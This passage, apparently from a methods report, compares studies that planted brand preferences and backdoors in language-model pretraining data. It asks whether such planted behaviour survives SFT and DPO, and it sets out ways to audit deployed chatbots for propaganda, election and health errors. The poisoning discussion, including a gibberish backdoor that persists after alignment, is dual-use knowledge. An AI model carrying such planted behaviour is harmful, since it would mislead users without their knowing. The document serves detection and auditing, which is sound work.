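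They also published no preference rates for their base models, only examples, such as a 7-billion-parameter model that recommended HP for high-volume printing, so retention cannot be calculated. For example, a shift of 40 points before alignment and 10 afterwards would mean 25% retention, similar to that of Graf and colleagues' mid-sized models.

The studies differ in at least seven other ways.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
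|---|---|---|
| Entity pairs | 50 product and 50 factual | 3 product |
| Planted answers | Written by GPT-4o, one sentence in the published example | Written by hand, usually three sentences |
| Planted formats | Chat templates of five existing models | One simple layout per model |
| Alignment | SFT and DPO on OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF, collections of helpful and safe conversations | One SFT recipe, no DPO |
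| Parameters | 604 million to 7 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Pre-training | 100 billion tokens at every size | About nine hours on four computing nodes for the largest model |
| Score | Share of prompts on which the target answer is more probable | Apparently an average probability |

Some of these differences suggest possible explanations. The five planted templates may have taught the models a preference that depends less on format and so carried over to the OLMo template, which was not among the five. The alignment data may also have mattered, since a longer or more varied SFT could change a model more. Size alone is an unlikely explanation because the ranges overlap. Graf and colleagues also planted much more text for each entity pair, which should have made the preference stronger.

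None of this identifies the cause, because the studies changed all seven factors at once. Even if only one had an effect, the results would look the same whichever one it was. Two factors might also matter only in combination. For example, DPO might preserve a preference that the model learned in several formats but not one it learned in a single format.

Backdoor studies also give mixed results on whether planted behaviour survives alignment training. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish, and it still worked on up to 100% of prompts after SFT and DPO. Souly and colleagues used SFT to simulate alignment training in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which cut their backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. Persistence evidently depends on the planted behaviour and the training that follows, so one study's retention rate is a poor guide to another's.

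A more informative experiment would change one thing at a time. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models, including versions from before SFT, after SFT and after DPO. A tester could use these to measure the missing shift before alignment, then train the same base models with Graf and colleagues' SFT recipe. If the preference largely disappeared, the difference in alignment training would be the likely cause. If it survived, the tester would next vary the pre-training, starting with the number of planted formats.

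## Auditing deployed chatbots without a clean model

An auditor who suspects that a public chatbot favours HP can ask it held-out questions and classify the answers, but has no clean model's rate to subtract from the result and cannot see the training data.

Many public chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false statement may come from a page published that morning rather than from training. The company can also replace the model, its instructions or its search tool without announcing it. An audit can therefore measure how often users get a wrong answer, but it can seldom show that planted material caused the errors.

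### How the choice of questions sets the rate

Two audits in spring 2025 looked for the influence of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. About seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers supported such claims.

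*Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports that NewsGuard used 15 false narratives. NewsGuard's auditors normally write three prompts per claim, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*: an innocent question, a prompt that assumes the claim is true, and one that imitates a malign user who wants propaganda. If they did so here and gave each chatbot every prompt once, there were 450 answers. Alyukov and colleagues ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and gave each copy the same 13 prompts, which produced 416 answers.

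The malign prompts probably account for part of the gap. A chatbot that writes a false news article on request has failed a test of its safeguards, but it may well give the right answer to a reader who asks whether the story is true. NewsGuard defends these prompts because propagandists use chatbots this way. But an auditor who wants to know how often ordinary users get the falsehood should report results for the three kinds of prompt separately.

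The 2025 study shows how much the mix of prompts can matter. Of its 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five concerned details so obscure that hardly anyone except Pravda had covered them. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts (9%), 20 of 160 answers about the obscure details (12.5%), and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. The same chatbots on the same day could therefore have had a citation rate of zero or 12.5%, depending on which prompts the researchers chose. A speaker in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the transcript of a think-tank event, described a similar pattern in a study of questions about the war in Ukraine. About one in five queries returned citations of Russian state media, and the share rose as the questions went from neutral to biased to malicious.

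Chance probably does not explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even with an intraclass correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same claim, the 95% intervals would run from about 20% to 47% for NewsGuard and from zero to about 12% for the later study. But the audits differed in their chatbots, dates and scoring. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard published neither its full prompts nor its coding rules, and that it mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. This suggests that NewsGuard did separate at least some of these answers, but outsiders cannot settle the point without the coding rules.

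Audits of election questions in 2026 disagree even more.

- States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI to common voter questions about three states.
- The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven products in October. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 5.1% of all answers had at least one clear factual error.
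- The startup Forum AI tested four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI used its own AI model as the judge.

Counting answers with "at least one" error penalises long answers. If 2% of a chatbot's statements are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with three statements contains an error 6% of the time. An answer with 20 statements does so 33% of the time:

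1 − 0.98³ = 6%, and 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

A question that invites a long answer can raise the error rate per answer more than fivefold even if the chatbot is no less reliable. Also reporting errors per statement would make audits easier to compare.

IFPG's other figures show that the error rate also depends on how an error is defined and which products are included. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions and a quarter of Copilot's were wrong or outdated. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, leaving out those two would lower the rate from 13.9% to about 8%.

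In health, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five areas that attract misinformation. Two experts rated the 250 answers and judged 49.6% problematic (30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly"), according to HealthDay's (2026) report on the *BMJ Open* paper. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, so a different mix of topics would have changed the overall rate. The answers date from February 2025, so the results don't describe the chatbots of late 2026.

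### Web search as another source of the falsehood

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, topics on which a search finds little reliable material. They reason that successfully manipulated models would cite Pravda in response to all kinds of prompts, whereas the citations they found clustered on obscure claims. Data voids explain the citations well but do not rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, whether or not it aims at them, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot entirely dismiss a campaign that targets these voids.

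The citations are also weak evidence about training. A link shows that the search tool retrieved a page, but a model can repeat a falsehood it learned in training without linking to anything. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data, so some models have probably been trained on it. This finding does not establish whether a particular developer filtered the content out or whether it changed any answers.

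An auditor can narrow down the source of a falsehood by asking each question with web search on and off. If the falsehood appears only with search on, a retrieved page is the likely source. If it also appears with search off, it probably comes from the model's parameters or from the company's hidden instructions. In the second case, the auditor can ask for a detail that occurs only in the suspected text, such as an invented name or an arbitrary number. A model that supplies the same detail without searching has very likely learned it from that text or a copy of it. This does not show that anyone published the text to influence chatbots.

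Switching search off often means using an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to the model. The API's answers may differ from the public product's. When IFPG reported Claude's errors, Anthropic told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the testing went through the API. IFPG replied that an internal comparison had found similar answers in the web interface. Auditors can avoid this dispute by putting a random sample of the questions through both the API and the web interface and publishing both error rates.

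Search results can also serve as a baseline. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The researchers asked four search engines and six chatbots with web access a neutral question about each narrative, then one that assumed it was true. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time and left it wholly unchallenged less often than the ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links.

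This comparison shows whether a chatbot exposes users to more falsehoods than they would otherwise see, which is useful even if the cause is unknown. But the two standards are not quite equivalent, because a page of search results passed if it had one relevant link that did not uncritically repeat the falsehood, whether or not a user would open it.

### Updates that nobody announces

States United happened to be collecting data when Google changed its product. From 28 to 30 January 2026, Google AI's answers to election questions in a private browser window averaged about 225 words. From about 2 February, many were just a nine-word sentence above a list of links. The written summaries returned on some days, including 10 to 12 February, then disappeared again.

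The change affected two of the study's comparisons. The researchers wanted to know whether Google AI answers differently when the user has a history of visiting sites sceptical of elections. They collected all 79 answers for that profile between 2 and 26 February, and every one was a list of links. Nearly all of these answers came after the change and none came before it, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of browsing history from the effect of the change. Alternating between the two profiles each day would have kept them comparable.

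The other comparison is of accuracy. In autumn 2025, States United found errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's, and a few months later it found none. Part of Google's improvement came from returning lists of links instead of written answers, which left fewer places for errors such as wrong deadlines. ChatGPT improved while still writing answers, although the later round covered three states instead of six. When the researchers asked Google AI why its format had changed, it mentioned accuracy and advertising revenue, but this is poor evidence because a chatbot has no dependable knowledge of its owner's decisions.

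An update can raise an error rate in the same way. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Mezha reports that Sadeghi attributes the rise to chatbots using live search results to answer some questions they used to decline. Suppose a chatbot given 100 prompts repeats a false claim 18 times, gives the truth 42 times and declines to answer 40 times. If it then answers every prompt with the same accuracy, it repeats the false claim 30 times. Users read more false statements, even though the chatbot's answers are no less accurate than before.

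To notice such changes, the auditor should record the date, the product's version label, the subscription, the location and the full text of every answer. Asking a small set of fixed questions every day can reveal a sudden change in length, format or refusals. The auditor can also put the same questions to an open model stored on their own computer, with fixed settings and no web search. Because that model's parameters cannot change, a shift in its scores would point to a problem with the judge or the scoring.

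### What daily questioning adds

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that answers were mostly reliable and that no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers changed from day to day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five models as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. It reports that several were inconsistent about when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they correctly gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others they gave 2022.

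If a chatbot gives the wrong year on 14 of 70 days, an auditor who asks only once has an 80% chance of getting the correct answer and missing the problem. Scattered errors are likely due to random sampling, while an unbroken run may mean that the company changed the product or that a misleading page ranked highly in search results for those two weeks. Asking several times within an hour helps separate these explanations, because neither the product nor the web is likely to change much in that time.

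Alyukov and colleagues measured same-day variation with their parallel copies. For ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, two copies disagreed about whether to support a false claim in 3–4% of cases, but for Gemini the figure was 17%. Gemini supported the claims in 13.5% of its answers. If that probability had been the same for every prompt, two copies would have disagreed more often:

2 × 0.135 × 0.865 = 23%

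The lower observed figure suggests that certain prompts produced the falsehood more reliably than others. An auditor should look at those prompts first.

Daily answers also help to identify ordinary causes of error. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that the model had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526 without also subtracting those of 1 August. These errors came from outdated information and an incomplete calculation, so neither is a sign of tampering. The study is limited by having only 22 questions. Putting each one to five models every day for 70 days could give 7,700 answers, but they would still cover only 22 topics.

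Repeated tests can also show whether a chatbot's answers change after a correction is published. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims before and after writing about them, and got misinformation both times. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in total. Before a fact check appears, a chatbot may have little reliable material to find. Afterwards, a lack of material is a weaker explanation for errors, although the chatbot's search tool may still miss the article.

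If errors do become rarer after a correction, an update to the product might be the reason. The auditor can check this with similar claims that nobody has corrected yet:

effect of correction = change on corrected claims − change on uncorrected claims

If the error rate falls from 30% to 10% on corrected claims and from 30% to 22% on uncorrected claims, the correction accounts for about 12 of the 20 percentage points, assuming both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

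### Measuring a product preference from outside

For product preferences, the auditor can build a baseline into the questions by swapping brand names. Suppose each question describes two printers, one cheaper to run and one faster, and asks which to buy. In half of the questions, HP makes the cheaper printer and Epson the faster one, and in the other half the names are swapped. The auditor also balances the order in which the brands appear.

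If the chatbot ignores the names and chooses the cheaper printer 65% of the time, it will choose HP on 65% of questions in the half where HP is cheaper and 35% in the other half. The average is 50%, however the chatbot weighs speed against cost. An average above 50% must therefore come from the names or from chance.

| Comparison | Share choosing the brand named first in this column |
|---|---|
| HP (cheaper) or Epson (faster) | HP, 75% |
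| HP (faster) or Epson (cheaper) | HP, 45% |
| HP or an invented brand, descriptions balanced | HP, 80% |
| Epson or an invented brand, descriptions balanced | Epson, 70% |

In this invented example, the chatbot chooses HP 60% of the time on average, so the name adds 10 points. The last two rows show that both real brands benefit from familiarity, HP more than Epson. If Epson had lost to the invented brand, the chatbot would seem to be biased against Epson, which could come from planted criticism or honest bad reviews.

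An auditor who invents a brand should check that no real company uses the name, and should either switch off web search or say in the question that the manufacturer is new. Otherwise the chatbot may search for the company, find nothing and warn the user against buying from it.

The 10 points measure preference for a brand name rather than preference shift, because a clean model might also favour HP. Asking several rival chatbots the same questions gives a rough idea of what is normal. If the rivals choose HP on 55% to 62% of questions, a rate of 60% is unremarkable. A rate of 85% would deserve investigation, although planted text is only one possible cause.

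An audit should also continue beyond the first reply. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates to three invented voters, and all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, four of them gave lists. An audit with one question per conversation would have recorded no recommendations. The lists followed the voters' stated political views, so they are not evidence that the chatbots favoured a party.

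### Keeping the questions held out

A question is no longer held out once the company can prepare for it. After the propaganda experiment in July, NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Microsoft's search summaries had failed, and those queries no longer produce a summary. Google told NPR it had already updated some responses. Repeating those queries would now measure these repairs, but the products might still fail on similar questions that nobody had reported.

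If auditors publish questions with their correct answers, a chatbot with web search can find them immediately, and the text may enter the training data of later models. Full Fact publishes both in the appendix to its report, which lets others check the scoring but makes those 22 questions less useful in future rounds.

Some testers keep part of their questions private. Google did this with its factuality benchmark to prevent overfitting, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. An outside auditor can keep its questions only partly private, because every question typed into a public chatbot reaches the company's servers.

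NewsGuard uses new questions for each audit. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims then spreading online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. New claims are hard to prepare for, but they also vary in difficulty, so the drop from 35% the previous September could be due to either better chatbots or easier claims.

Overlapping question sets can separate these two explanations. The auditor writes 200 questions and divides them at random into four blocks of 50. The first round uses blocks 1 and 2, the second uses 2 and 3, and the third uses 3 and 4. The auditor publishes each block after its last use. Suppose the error rate on block 2 falls from 30% in the first round to 24% in the second, when the new block 3 has an error rate of 31%. Random division makes the blocks similar in difficulty, so the 7-point gap may mean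 that the company has repaired answers to questions it had already seen. With only 50 questions per block, chance could also produce a gap of that size, so the auditor would need larger blocks or the same pattern over several rounds to distinguish repair from chance.
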